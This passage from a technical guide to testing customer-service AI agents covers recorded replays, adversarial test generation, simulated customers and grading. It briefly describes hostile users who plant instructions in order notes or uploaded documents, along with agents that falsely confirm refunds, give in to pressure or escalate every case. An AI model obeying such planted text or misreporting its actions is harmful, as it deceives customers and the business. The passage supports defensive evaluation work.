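The case needs a fixed date because, on the real calendar, the kettle would fall outside the 30-day window on 29 November, and an agent that correctly refused the refund would start failing the test. The toaster is there to catch an agent that picks the wrong order. The software must restore the database and clear the agent's memory before every trial, or the second trial would begin with a kettle that the agent had already refunded.

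No participant should see the whole case. Jiang and colleagues give the simulated customer only the goal, the facts a customer would know, and reactions it can use only after the agent has said or shown something relevant. The simulator holds the database, and only the grader sees which outcomes are permitted. If the simulated customer were told about the refund error, it might ask "are you sure that went through?" and prompt the agent to check. Limiting what the simulated customer knows does not ensure that it behaves like a real one.

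This case needs a matching one in which the refund tool works the first time and the agent passes only if it issues the refund. Otherwise an agent that escalates every refund request would pass. Jiang and colleagues likewise use pairs of cases that differ only in what a lookup returns, such as an order still on its way and an order marked as delivered that the customer never received.

Before the case joins the suite, someone should check that a correct conversation passes it. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had models write test tasks from successful agent runs, then discarded about a quarter of the tasks because the original run did not meet the task's own requirements. The agent version that caused the complaint should also fail the case in at least some trials. Kohl and colleagues recommend writing that failing test before attempting a fix.

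### When the recording no longer applies

A recording contains only the responses to requests the old version made. If a new version looks up the delivery company's tracking record and the old one never did, the recording has no result to play back. Song warns that recorded results stop being valid once the agent departs from the recorded path in this way.

The customer's recorded messages have the same problem. Suppose the new version asks, "Would you like a replacement instead?" and the next recorded message is "48213". The test can no longer show how the new version would have handled the conversation.

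*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon a run departs from its recording when a different model takes over. The experiment copied coding-agent runs at 30% and 70% of their length, then let either the same model or another one continue. When a different model took over at 30%, its first action differed from the recording in about three-quarters of cases, and only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps were still valid. When it took over at 70%, 34% to 39% of the remaining steps were still valid. Some of this divergence was ordinary variation, because even the same model often departed from its own recording.

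Customer-service agents should diverge less than coding agents, because a coding agent can type any command, whereas the retailer's agent has only two tools and a policy search. But replay is least dependable when the model changes, which is when a team most wants its old cases to work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the recorded tool results from past investigations and comparing its conclusions. This can show whether the new model draws different conclusions from the same evidence, but not whether it would have gathered that evidence itself.

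The test software also needs to handle requests that have no recorded answer sensibly. Kamiński and colleagues return an error, so a new approach counts as a failure even if it would have worked. They accept this because it gives every model the same conditions. This method suits a company poorly, because the test could reject an agent that had found a better way to help.

It is better to report such a trial separately, as neither a pass nor a fail. An engineer can then add the missing answer to the test double or move the case to a simulated environment. Leaving these trials out of the results can make the pass rate misleading. Suppose that after a change of model, the agent departs from the recording in 30 of the retailer's 200 cases and passes 160 of the other 170. The pass rate without the 30 is 94%, but the rate for the whole suite could be anything from 80% to 95%. The 30 omitted cases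 are also the ones in which the agent's behavior has changed most.

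## Generating adversarial cases and maintaining the suite

The invented retailer's test for a failed refund covers one $40 kettle, one opening message and one tool error. An engineer can make the agent pass it by adding an instruction such as "If the refund tool returns an error, tell the customer." But the agent might still promise the money when the tool times out without returning anything, or when the customer insists on a yes or no, and the recorded case tests neither situation. Testers therefore expand a recorded failure into a family of cases that differ from it in known ways.

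### One failed refund, many cases

In the original case, the agent can try again and confirm a single $40 refund, or say plainly that the payment has not gone through and escalate. Each invented case below changes one thing about the original.

| Change | New case | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "kettle turned up bust, can i get my 40 back" | Same as in the original |
| Manner | The customer is curt and answers one question at a time | Same as in the original |
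| Order of information | The customer gives the toaster's order number, then corrects it two messages later | Same as in the original, leaving the toaster alone |
| Amount | The kettle cost $200, or $201 | At $200, same as in the original; at $201, escalate without requesting a refund |
| Delivery date | The kettle arrived 30 days ago, or 31 | At 30 days, same as in the original; at 31, issue no refund |
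| Tool fault | The refund tool pays the $40 but times out before confirming | Check the order before trying again, so that the customer gets $40 only once |
| Pressure | The customer asks three times for a promise that the money is on its way | Promise nothing until the refund exists |
| Claimed promise | The customer says an earlier chat offered $60, but no record of it exists | Refund no more than $40 |

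Rewording a request should not change the outcome, but an extra dollar or day should if it crosses a threshold. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of variation in its 668 customer-support tickets. Many tickets come in pairs with the same opening message but different facts and outcomes, so an agent that always gives the same answer fails at least one of them. Others fall on either side of a threshold, such as flight delays of 179 and 180 minutes. Every model tested had severe failures when customers corrected themselves partway through.

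Writing test cases at a policy's limit often exposes a gap in the policy. For example, "within 30 days of delivery" leaves unclear whether the 30th day counts, and the policy owner has to decide before anyone can grade the case. The case in which a customer claims an earlier chat promised $60 also needs a companion case in which the chat did offer it. After the Air Canada ruling, the retailer might have to honor that offer, so the agent should escalate.

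Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Five wordings, four manners, three orders of information, four amounts, five tool behaviors and three kinds of pressure make 3,600 combinations, and five trials of each would take 18,000 conversations. Changing one thing at a time requires only 18 new cases, but it misses failures that occur only when two conditions combine. For example, an agent might report a timeout honestly to a patient customer but give in to an impatient one. A sensible compromise is to add the few combinations that staff have seen go wrong. Even 18 variants added to a suite of 200 cases would make up 8% of the new total, so the team should report results by family as well as overall.

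Some kinds of variation need more test cases than others. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that rewording requests had little effect on most leading models' accuracy on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, but markedly reduced accuracy for several models on a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. The suggested reason is that a customer-service request allows only a few valid sequences of tool calls, however it is phrased. The retailer's agent has just two tools, so a few rewordings of each case are probably enough, and more of the effort should go into varying amounts, dates and conflicting claims.

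Most models in that study also recovered from tool errors and timeouts, although the study did not test changes to a tool's data format. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) includes such changes, along with rate limits and denied permissions. It can also repeat a fault exactly, so a team can give two versions of an agent the same fault at the same point.

### Difficult customers and hostile ones

The customers in the table are honest, though they may be mistaken or impatient. Hostile users want something they have no right to, such as another person's address or refund. Some impersonate a customer or an employee. Others hide instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a message, an uploaded document or the notes on an order. An attacker who uses an order note may never talk to the agent, because the agent can read the note while looking up information for someone else's conversation.

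*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) creates adversarial cases by altering the tool results in ordinary scenarios. Some alterations insert hostile instructions into text fields, while others introduce harmless difficulties such as an error message or 1,500 words of irrelevant detail. After each alteration, the benchmark regenerates the expected result, because the agent should reply differently when a lookup fails than when it succeeds.

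An honest customer who has changed email address since placing an order will fail the retailer's identity check, just as an impostor would. The agent can't tell them apart, so it should withhold the order details from both and escalate. The suite should also pair each hostile test case with an honest one, such as an order note asking the courier to leave the parcel with a neighbor. Otherwise an agent could pass by refusing to help whenever it reads anything unusual.

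Song argues that access checks must hold even if the model obeys an embedded instruction. Testers should therefore also send the forbidden request directly to the refund tool and confirm that the tool rejects it. They should report results for honest and hostile cases in separate columns. The hostile pass rate is a poor guide to how often live conversations go wrong, because testers choose those cases for their difficulty.

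### Ways to generate variants

The simplest generator is a template with blanks for the item, price and delivery date. A short program fills them in and works out the correct outcome from the policy. This works well for testing rules about amounts and dates, but the messages soon sound alike.

A language model can produce more natural variety. Song suggests dozens of variations per scenario, with different phrasing, personas and tool failures. But the model may change the facts as well as the style. If it makes the customer angrier by having them say they threw the kettle away, the correct outcome may change. Devanathan and colleagues avoid this by letting their 14 customer behaviors affect only how and when the customer reveals information.

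In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) build test cases from the tool calls that a correct solution requires. Their program samples plausible sequences of calls and picks a varied set, and a model then writes a customer and database records to fit each sequence. The model makes the task harder by adding misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left, and by making the customer less cooperative. On retail tasks, Gemini-3-Flash passed 88% of an existing benchmark but 44% of the new one. When a different model played the customer, the pass rates were 87% and 55%. The existing tasks had evidently become too easy for Gemini-3-Flash, but the study doesn't show that real customers are as difficult as the simulated ones in the new tasks.

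Testers can sometimes check a relation between two answers instead of comparing each answer with an expected one. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a review that collected 191 such relations for language tasks. The simplest is that paraphrasing a message should not change the answer. At the retailer, rewording a request must not change the refund, but raising the price from $200 to $201 must change the outcome from a refund to an escalation.

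Such checks miss consistent mistakes, since an agent that wrongly refuses every wording of a request satisfies the first relation. They also raise false alarms. If the agent handles each of two wordings correctly 90% of the time, the results will differ in 18% of single-trial comparisons even when wording has no effect. Each version of a request therefore needs several trials.

### Search guided by past failures

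A search program uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tried this on two in-car navigation assistants, one of them BMW's own, and on language models' responses to unsafe requests. They describe each navigation request as a list of features covering its content (type of venue, cuisine, minimum rating), its style (polite or slangy, for example) and disturbances such as missing or misheard words. These features can be combined in 11.7 million ways.

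The program starts with 20 random combinations. A language model writes each one as a request, the assistant answers, and the program scores the answer, partly using another language model. Requests that got poor answers are more likely to become parents of the next batch. The program swaps features between parents, so a child might combine one parent's cuisine with the other's slang, and changes a few features at random. It repeats the cycle for two or three hours. Rules exclude impossible combinations, such as a cuisine for a car repair shop, and the program discards requests that are too similar to others.

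STELLAR found an average of 2.5 times, and up to 4.3 times, as many failures as the methods it was compared with, including random generation and a systematic method that covers combinations of four features. An experienced BMW tester said the failures were realistic and that earlier testing had missed two of the nine types.

The counts are somewhat uncertain because the scoring model's scores matched human ratings of the navigation answers only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and a search that rewards low scores will tend to find inputs that the model scores incorrectly. Wordy answers could also count as failures. Every test was a single request, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a refund conversation with six or seven turns.

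The same researchers ran over a million tests for a follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026). The advantage was smaller on BMW's navigation assistant, where the original search found about 196 failures per run and random generation found about 125. On a BMW prototype for controlling car functions, guided search had a significant advantage with only one of three models.

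The original search also tended to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. In equal-sized samples of failures, it covered 72% of the clusters on average, compared with 78% for random generation. Sorokin and colleagues then changed the search to reward requests unlike the failures already found, and to replace some unproductive requests with new ones far from those failures. This version also covered 78% of the clusters, and it usually found more failures than random generation, though fewer than the original search. It is the better choice for a test suite, because a variety of failures is more useful there than many versions of the same one.

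*AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies guided test generation to customer-service agents for an airline, a bank, a retailer and a telecom company. A language model talks to the agent and extracts policy statements from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a booking must have the same cabin class". The program combines these statements with 91 instructions for altering a test, such as leaving out a required detail. In retail, 126 statements give 11,466 possible pairs, but a run tries at most 400. The program learns which instructions tend to produce usable tests.

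The researchers checked whether the tests would catch a harmful change by rewriting one policy passage at a time in each agent's instructions. The tests caught all eight changes to the airline agent but only four of the eight to the retail agent. One of the missed changes concerned handing a customer over to staff.

If the tests take the policy from the agent's own replies and the agent consistently quotes the wrong returns window, the tests will require the wrong window. The method suits an outside tester who can't see the policy, but the retailer should take its expected outcomes from the policy itself. The retailer should also test both sides of each limit, because a test at $201 alone can't distinguish an agent that follows the policy from one that escalates everything. Lin and colleagues tested both sides of fewer than a quarter of the limits their tests covered.

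### Checking the generated cases

A generated case may be impossible to complete. In *SpecOps* (2026), one model writes a test and another reviews it. The reviewer caught a test that told an email agent to reply with third-quarter projections that did not exist. Solving the case is a stronger check than reviewing it. Devanathan and colleagues wrote a program that follows the policy rules and confirmed that it could resolve every ticket. People who had not seen the answers also checked that each ticket had only one correct outcome.

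Keren and colleagues use a language model as the solver but give it the correct tool calls as hints, in shuffled order and with some details missing. The hints help it complete cases that an ordinary agent would fail, so their checker is less likely than Dialpad's filter to reject a case merely because it is difficult. The researchers tested the checker on existing tasks with known defects. Of the tasks it accepted, all of the airline tasks and 97% of the retail tasks were valid. However, it rejected 25% of the valid airline tasks and 17% of the valid retail tasks, so a person should review the rejects before anyone deletes them.

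A test case can describe a possible situation and still have the wrong expected answer. In the four businesses Lin and colleagues studied, only 63% to 83% of the tests were valid and relied solely on behavior that the agent's instructions, tools or documents define. Those shares are approximate because a language model checked the tests, and it agreed with a human expert on 85% of a sample of 60. They are still low enough that unchecked cases should not block a release. Song requires experts to validate a synthetic case before it joins the main reference set, and has at least two experts label a sample independently. If the experts keep disagreeing, the policy is probably ambiguous.

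The grading rule also needs to be tested. Devanathan and colleagues altered each required field and action one at a time and confirmed that the grader rejected every altered result. For the kettle, that would mean checking that the grader rejects each of three wrong results: a $41 refund, a refund on the toaster, and two $40 refunds.

It is harder to establish whether a real customer would behave as the case describes. Two experts reviewed 50 of the navigation requests that Sorokin and colleagues generated and judged 93.5% of them valid on average, but a request can be valid even if hardly anybody makes it. The retailer could require each trait of an honest customer, such as correcting an order number, to appear in at least one real trace. This would make no sense for hostile cases, because attackers look for things nobody has tried.

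Removing duplicates by comparing text can delete the most useful cases. "My $200 kettle arrived broken" and "My $201 kettle arrived broken" are almost identical, but one calls for a refund and the other for an escalation. Keren and colleagues compare the tool calls that each task requires and keep one representative of each group. That would keep both kettle cases, but it would also group a case with a polite customer and a case with one who presses for a promise. A safer rule is to treat two cases as duplicates only if the facts, the tool behavior, the expected outcome and the customer's conduct all match.

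### Held-out cases

A team that uses a fixed suite will gradually fit the agent to it, even if nobody intends to. Suppose the retailer holds out 50 of its 200 cases, so that nobody who tunes the agent may see them. The agent passes 127 of the 150 visible cases and 42 of the held-out ones. The engineers read the 23 visible failures and add an instruction for each. The new version passes 146 visible cases and 43 held-out ones. Its overall pass rate has risen from 84.5% to 94.5%, but nearly all of the gain comes from cases the engineers had read.

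Scores can rise through luck alone. Suppose an engineer tries 20 rewordings of the instructions, none of which makes any difference, and each visible case has an 85% chance of passing in any run. The best of the 20 will score about 90% on average. If the engineer keeps that version, the score rises five points although the agent is no better. Programs that rewrite the instructions automatically make the problem worse because they can make hundreds of attempts overnight. Song forbids such a program to change the criteria it is scored on. It should also have no access to the held-out cases.

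When the team divides the suite into visible and held-out sets, it should keep each family in one set, including any cases derived from the same incident. If one wording of the failed kettle refund is visible and another is held out, fixing the first will probably fix the second, and the held-out result will look better than it should.

Held-out cases also become less useful with use. When a release fails one, somebody usually has to read it to find the cause. Under Song's rule, the team then moves that case to the ordinary regression suite and replaces it with a new one. The replacement should come from a recent conversation or an unused family, because a light rewrite of the inspected case would reveal little. Even unread cases become less useful if the team keeps submitting versions until one passes, because luck then affects which version passes, as with the 20 rewordings. The team should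 log every attempt and replace some held-out cases after repeated use.

### Retiring cases and reading the pass rate

A policy change makes some expected outcomes wrong. If the retailer cuts its refund window to 14 days, for example, an old case may still require a refund for a 20-day-old kettle. After each policy change, Devanathan and colleagues solve all existing tickets again under the new rules and separate those whose rule has changed from the rest. The kettle case is worth keeping with its expected outcome reversed, because it tests whether the agent has stopped applying the old window. The team may also need a case for a customer who bought before the change, if the old terms still cover that order.

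Other cases become obsolete, for example when the retailer stops selling gift cards. Song allows a team to update or retire cases through a formal review, but never to drop a failing case so that a release can pass. The policy owner should make the decision, since they gain nothing from the release going out on time.

Some failing cases are themselves wrong, however. Keren and colleagues note that researchers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench. The team should correct such a case, record the reason, and run both the old and the new version of the agent on the corrected suite. It should also review a sample of passing cases. If it reviews only failures, it will find errors that lower the score and miss those that raise it, so every round of corrections will make the agent look better.

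A falling pass rate can likewise mislead. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) reports 38 test runs of a marketing assistant over four weeks, during which the main suite grew from 59 cases to 133. New cases came from staff use, failed releases and deliberate attempts to make the assistant fail. The pass rate fell from nearly 100% in the early runs to a low of 91.5%, a statistically significant downward trend that Maiorano attributes to harder tests.

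That explanation is plausible, but the assistant also changed over those weeks, and the paper does not report results for the original 59 cases separately. Maiorano also takes the decline as evidence that the team did not write its new tests to fit answers the assistant already gave, because such tests would have kept the pass rate steady or raised it. But the decline does not show whether the team had tuned the assistant to the old cases, since a tuned assistant would also do worse on new ones.

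Suppose the retailer's agent passes 190 of 200 cases. The team adds 40 harder ones, and the next version passes 24 of them. If it still passes 190 of the old cases, the overall rate falls from 95% to 89% even though the agent does as well on the old cases as before. If it passes only 180 of the old cases, the overall rate is 85%, and the agent has probably got worse. The team can tell these situations apart only if it reports the old and new cases separately or runs the previous version on the new cases.

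## Simulated customers and how they differ from real ones

The test case for the failed kettle refund needs someone to play the customer. Recorded messages stop fitting as soon as the agent asks a new question, and having people type the replies is slow, so testers often use a second language model. This simulated customer follows a script that sets out what the customer wants, what they know, how they talk and when to end the chat.

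### How τ-bench builds a customer

Many later benchmarks build on *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), which comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one of the shop tasks, a model plays a customer named Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, Mei wants whichever saves more money, but also wants to hear both amounts. In the script, Mei is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

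The software gives the model this script and the conversation so far, and the model writes the customer's next message. The agent can then look things up or change an order any number of times before it replies. Like a real customer, the simulated customer sees the reply but not the tool calls. The two take turns until the simulated customer produces a preset stop marker. A program then compares the shop's database with the one correct result, in which the bottle is being returned and nothing else has changed. It also checks that the agent mentioned both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

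Because the program accepts only one result, the script has to rule out all others. If the script doesn't name a payment method, the customer may pick one card in the first trial and another in the second, and one of the trials will fail even if the agent made no mistake. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to find such gaps. Some faults remained, and Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, counts 24 airline tasks with known problems.

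At launch in 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its shop score fell to about 25% on pass^8, which counts a task only if all eight trials succeed.

### Customers with tools, bank documents and voices

A customer who calls technical support often has to do something, such as restart a phone. τ²-bench, which Barres and others at Sierra released in June 2025, gives the simulated customer tools for such actions. *FraudBench* (2026) summarizes the design as a shared environment in which both agent and customer act. If the agent tells the simulated customer to restart the phone, nothing changes until the customer restarts it, so the agent has to give instructions the customer can follow.

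Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, announced in March 2026, added a simulated bank and telephone calls and fixed many of the older tasks. The bank comes from *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and the average task draws on about 19. Some of the agent's tools are described only in those documents, so an agent that doesn't find the right document can't use them.

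The bank's simulated customers also follow if-then rules. In one task, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reports finding one in a jacket pocket. The model playing the customer improvises everything the rules don't cover.

The best model passed 25.5% of the 97 banking tasks at launch. Even when the researchers gave the models exactly the documents they needed, none scored above 39.7%, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* page later listed GPT-5.5 at 37.4%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the Alibaba model already had that score when it was released in August.

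These scores don't all come from the same test. Sierra let the later models choose how to search, and Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to corrected tasks and an improved grader on 6 August. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the banking test in its main index, so the newest models may be missing from the ranking.

Scores in the older domains are much higher. *XYEval* (2026) reports 90.0% for GPT-5.5 on airline tasks and 97.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on telecom tasks. But when the testers added misleading suggestions to the same airline tasks, GPT-5.5's score dropped to 52.0%. Real customers fairly often propose the wrong fix with confidence, and the standard tests evidently include too few customers who do this.

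To simulate a telephone call, a model writes the caller's words. Sierra's *τ-voice* page explains that software then turns them into speech with a chosen accent, adds street noise, compresses the sound as a phone line would and drops parts of it. Every two seconds, another model decides whether the caller should interrupt. The best voice agent passed 30% of the tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text agents on the same tasks. The accents are synthetic, and all the callers speak English. The simulated caller also reads a transcript of the agent's speech, so it can never mishear the agent.

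### What 451 people did differently

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) measures how closely simulated customers resemble people. The researchers had people play the customer in all 165 original τ-bench tasks, with three people doing each task and 451 taking part in total. They then had 31 language models play the same role. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

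Each model's score for likeness to people runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six components. The table compares the best simulator's score with the score people get when one group of participants is measured against the others.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information: how much, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification: questions, doubt and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
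| Reactions to errors, such as anger or a change of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success rate at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent in a survey after the chat | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The first four components compare how often people and simulators show certain behaviors. For each behavior, the researchers double the smaller percentage, divide it by the sum of the two percentages and multiply by 100. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7 out of 100. Politeness markers such as "please" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives 48. The fifth component is 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over five levels of difficulty. The sixth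 uses a similar calculation for the survey ratings.

An average of 76 can hide a large mismatch, such as DeepSeek's score of 45 for style. The fourth component is also less specific than its name suggests, because it counts angry words and changes of plan in all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow an agent's mistake.

The difference is easier to see in the transcripts than in the scores. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an authentication error, tried again, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. The chat took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the request for a name and ZIP code in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

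In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized and asked for help finding the right booking, but also approved adding three extra bags to the wrong one.

A customer like that is easy to serve. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one. It did worse with four models specially trained to imitate people than with people themselves. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing, and one of these models sometimes opened the chat by introducing itself as the service agent. A low pass rate therefore doesn't show that the simulated customers are realistic.

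Asking the model to behave more like a person lowered its overall likeness score. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. The test covered only one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people either.

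The people in the study were also acting. They were paid volunteers in the United States following a script, and a customer who has really lost $40 may be curter or more stubborn. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out participants who played their part badly. That was reasonable, since some people rush through paid studies, but it may have removed some of the muddle that real customers bring. If so, the true gap between simulated and real customers is larger.

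### Changing the simulator, and changing the speaker

Changing the simulated customer can shift an agent's score more than a typical upgrade of the agent does. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere and the University of California, Irvine, found that the same GPT-4o agent passed 67.0% of τ-bench's shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports a larger jump on τ²-bench, where the same GLM-4.5-Air agent passed 57.0% of the shop tasks with Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5.

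The ranking of agents was steadier than their scores. Of the four agents in *Rufus-Air*, the same one came first on the shop tasks under all three simulators, though once by only 0.2 points. The ranking was less steady across two Japanese versions of the benchmark. *J-tau* (2026) reports results for seven models, and Kimi-K3 came sixth on one version's shop tasks, with 49.1%, and joint second on the other's, with 69.0%. The two versions instruct the simulated customer differently, and the one where Kimi-K3 scored lower also had more failures caused by the simulator. The versions probably differ in other ways too, so the instructions may not explain the whole change.

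Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the shop tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were small and not significant.

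The study doesn't establish why the agent did worse with the second group. One clue is that it more often took the right action with a wrong detail, such as the wrong item. It made this kind of error in 25.2% of tasks with the first group and 39.0% with the second. The rate with simulated customers was 32.2%, between the two, so a company that tested only with simulated customers would miss this gap.

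Simulated results also poorly predicted which tasks would be hard with real people. The researchers had sorted the tasks by how often GPT-4o passed them in five runs with a simulated customer. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks it had never passed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed three times out of five.

The sorting partly explains the first of these results. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks land in the hardest group through bad luck and look easier on later attempts. This kind of luck can't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because the agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so a second attempt should have moved the result up toward that average. But each level contained only three tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

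The failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24.5% of those with people. They blamed the customer for 62.2% of the failures with people. In a benchmark, a customer can fail by forgetting part of the script. The retailer's real customers have no script, so many such failures there would be misunderstandings that a better agent could clear up by asking one more question.

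### Why testers simulate anyway, and how to check the results

The main argument for simulation is that testing with people takes too long. Participants in the Cohere study were expected to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, if the invented retailer ran its 200 cases five times each with people, every new version would take more than 150 hours to test, and the engineers may want to try several versions in a day. A simulated customer also gets the same script every time, which no panel of people can match. It can also play a fraudster or somebody in distress without a bad answer hurting anyone.

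An overly helpful simulated customer has little effect on many comparisons between versions of an agent. If two versions both score 10 points too high, their ranking stays the same. But the comparison can mislead when one version relies more on the customer's help. Suppose a new version asks for the order number, email address, kind of damage and preferred remedy in a single message. A simulated customer will answer all four questions in order. A real one may type only "its cracked", and the version that looked quicker in testing then has to ask again or, worse, guess.

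The team should keep the simulator's model and instructions fixed while it compares versions of the agent. If the team switches to a newer simulator, it should also test the old agent with that simulator. Otherwise, it could mistake a jump like the one from 57.0% to 80.7% for an improvement in the agent.

The retailer should also read some of the simulated conversations, particularly the failures. Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise check 194 conversations from the banking tasks. In four of them, the simulated customer had made a mistake that could make even a perfect agent fail, such as inventing its identity details. At that rate, about 20 of the retailer's 1,000 trials would contain such a mistake. If the agent failed 60 trials, the simulator could be responsible for a third of the failures. Some simulators are designed to prevent these mistakes by tracking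 what the customer still has to ask for. *ARGUS* (2026) compares its own simulator, which follows an agenda, with one that does this.

Running the suite with two or three different simulators shows whether a result depends on one of them, but it can't reveal a fault they all share. Most of the general-purpose models in the Carnegie Mellon study erred in the same direction, so the team also needs evidence from people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses 483 of that study's human conversations as the standard for its own simulators. The retailer can use its own conversations, since it has 20,000 real ones a week. It can count how many customers give an order number in their first message, how many replies have three words or fewer, and how often customers correct the agent, then adjust the simulated customer until the figures are close. Zhou and colleagues advise using one set of conversations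 for the adjustment and another for the check. The second set matters because fixing one habit can make others worse, as their experiment with GPT-5-mini showed.

They also recommend having people do a small part of the suite, with easy and hard cases from every area, to see whether the agents still rank in the same order. The retailer might pick 30 cases and have three people do each, for a total of 90 conversations and about 14 hours of their time. This would measure the success rate to within roughly 10 points either way, which is probably enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 63.6% and 77.8%. But reliably detecting a difference between dialects like the one in the Cohere study would take about 300 conversations with each group.

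## Deciding whether a conversation passed

If the invented retailer runs each of its 200 cases five times, it has 1,000 conversations to grade, more than people can read before every release. Software therefore has to do most of the grading, and changing the grading software can change the pass rate more than improving the agent does.

### Five outcomes instead of two

Song assigns each conversation to one of five classes, because a plain pass or fail would give a needless handover the same weight as a leaked address. The table lists the classes from most to least serious, with invented examples from the retailer.

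| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibited action | The agent reads out another customer's address. |
| Incorrect conclusion | The agent tells a customer that the 30-day returns window has closed, although the kettle arrived 12 days ago. |
| Avoidable refusal or escalation | The agent hands a $40 refund to staff although it had everything it needed to pay it. |
| Appropriate refusal or escalation | The agent hands over a $350 refund, or explains that it can't confirm an order because the lookup failed. |
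| Correct resolution | The agent refunds $40 for the cracked kettle and confirms the payment. |

A conversation that fits more than one class is assigned to the most serious one. For example, if an agent refunds a kettle correctly but reads out somebody else's address, the conversation is classed as a prohibited action.

Counting avoidable escalations stops an agent from passing by escalating everything. Suppose 150 of the retailer's 200 cases call for a resolution and 50 for a refusal or an escalation. An agent that hands every customer to staff takes no prohibited action and draws no incorrect conclusion, so it would pass any test for harm alone, but it would have 150 avoidable escalations. Song limits avoidable escalations, based partly on how many cases staff can handle, and allows no prohibited actions.

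A single pass rate would also flag that agent, since it passes only 50 cases. But the rate can rise even when a new version introduces serious failures. Suppose the new version correctly issues refunds in eight cases that the old version escalated unnecessarily, but reveals addresses in two cases that the old version handled properly. The retailer should still block the release, even though the new version passes six more cases.

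Real models differ in this way. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared models on τ-bench's airline tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about the same share of tasks in all five trials, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often when simulated customers pressed for something the policy forbids.

### Comparing the final database with the expected one

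The most dependable check is to look at the company's records after the conversation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks, uses a program to compare the final database with the expected one and list the fields that differ. This catches a refund on the wrong order or a duplicate ticket, whatever the agent says it did. Because the check ignores the conversation itself, the agent can ask an extra question without failing.

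The comparison has to include records that should not have changed, or it will miss a mistaken refund on the toaster. It also needs an expected result for every acceptable outcome. The failed kettle refund has two acceptable outcomes, a $40 refund or no refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) proposes a checklist that includes both requirements.

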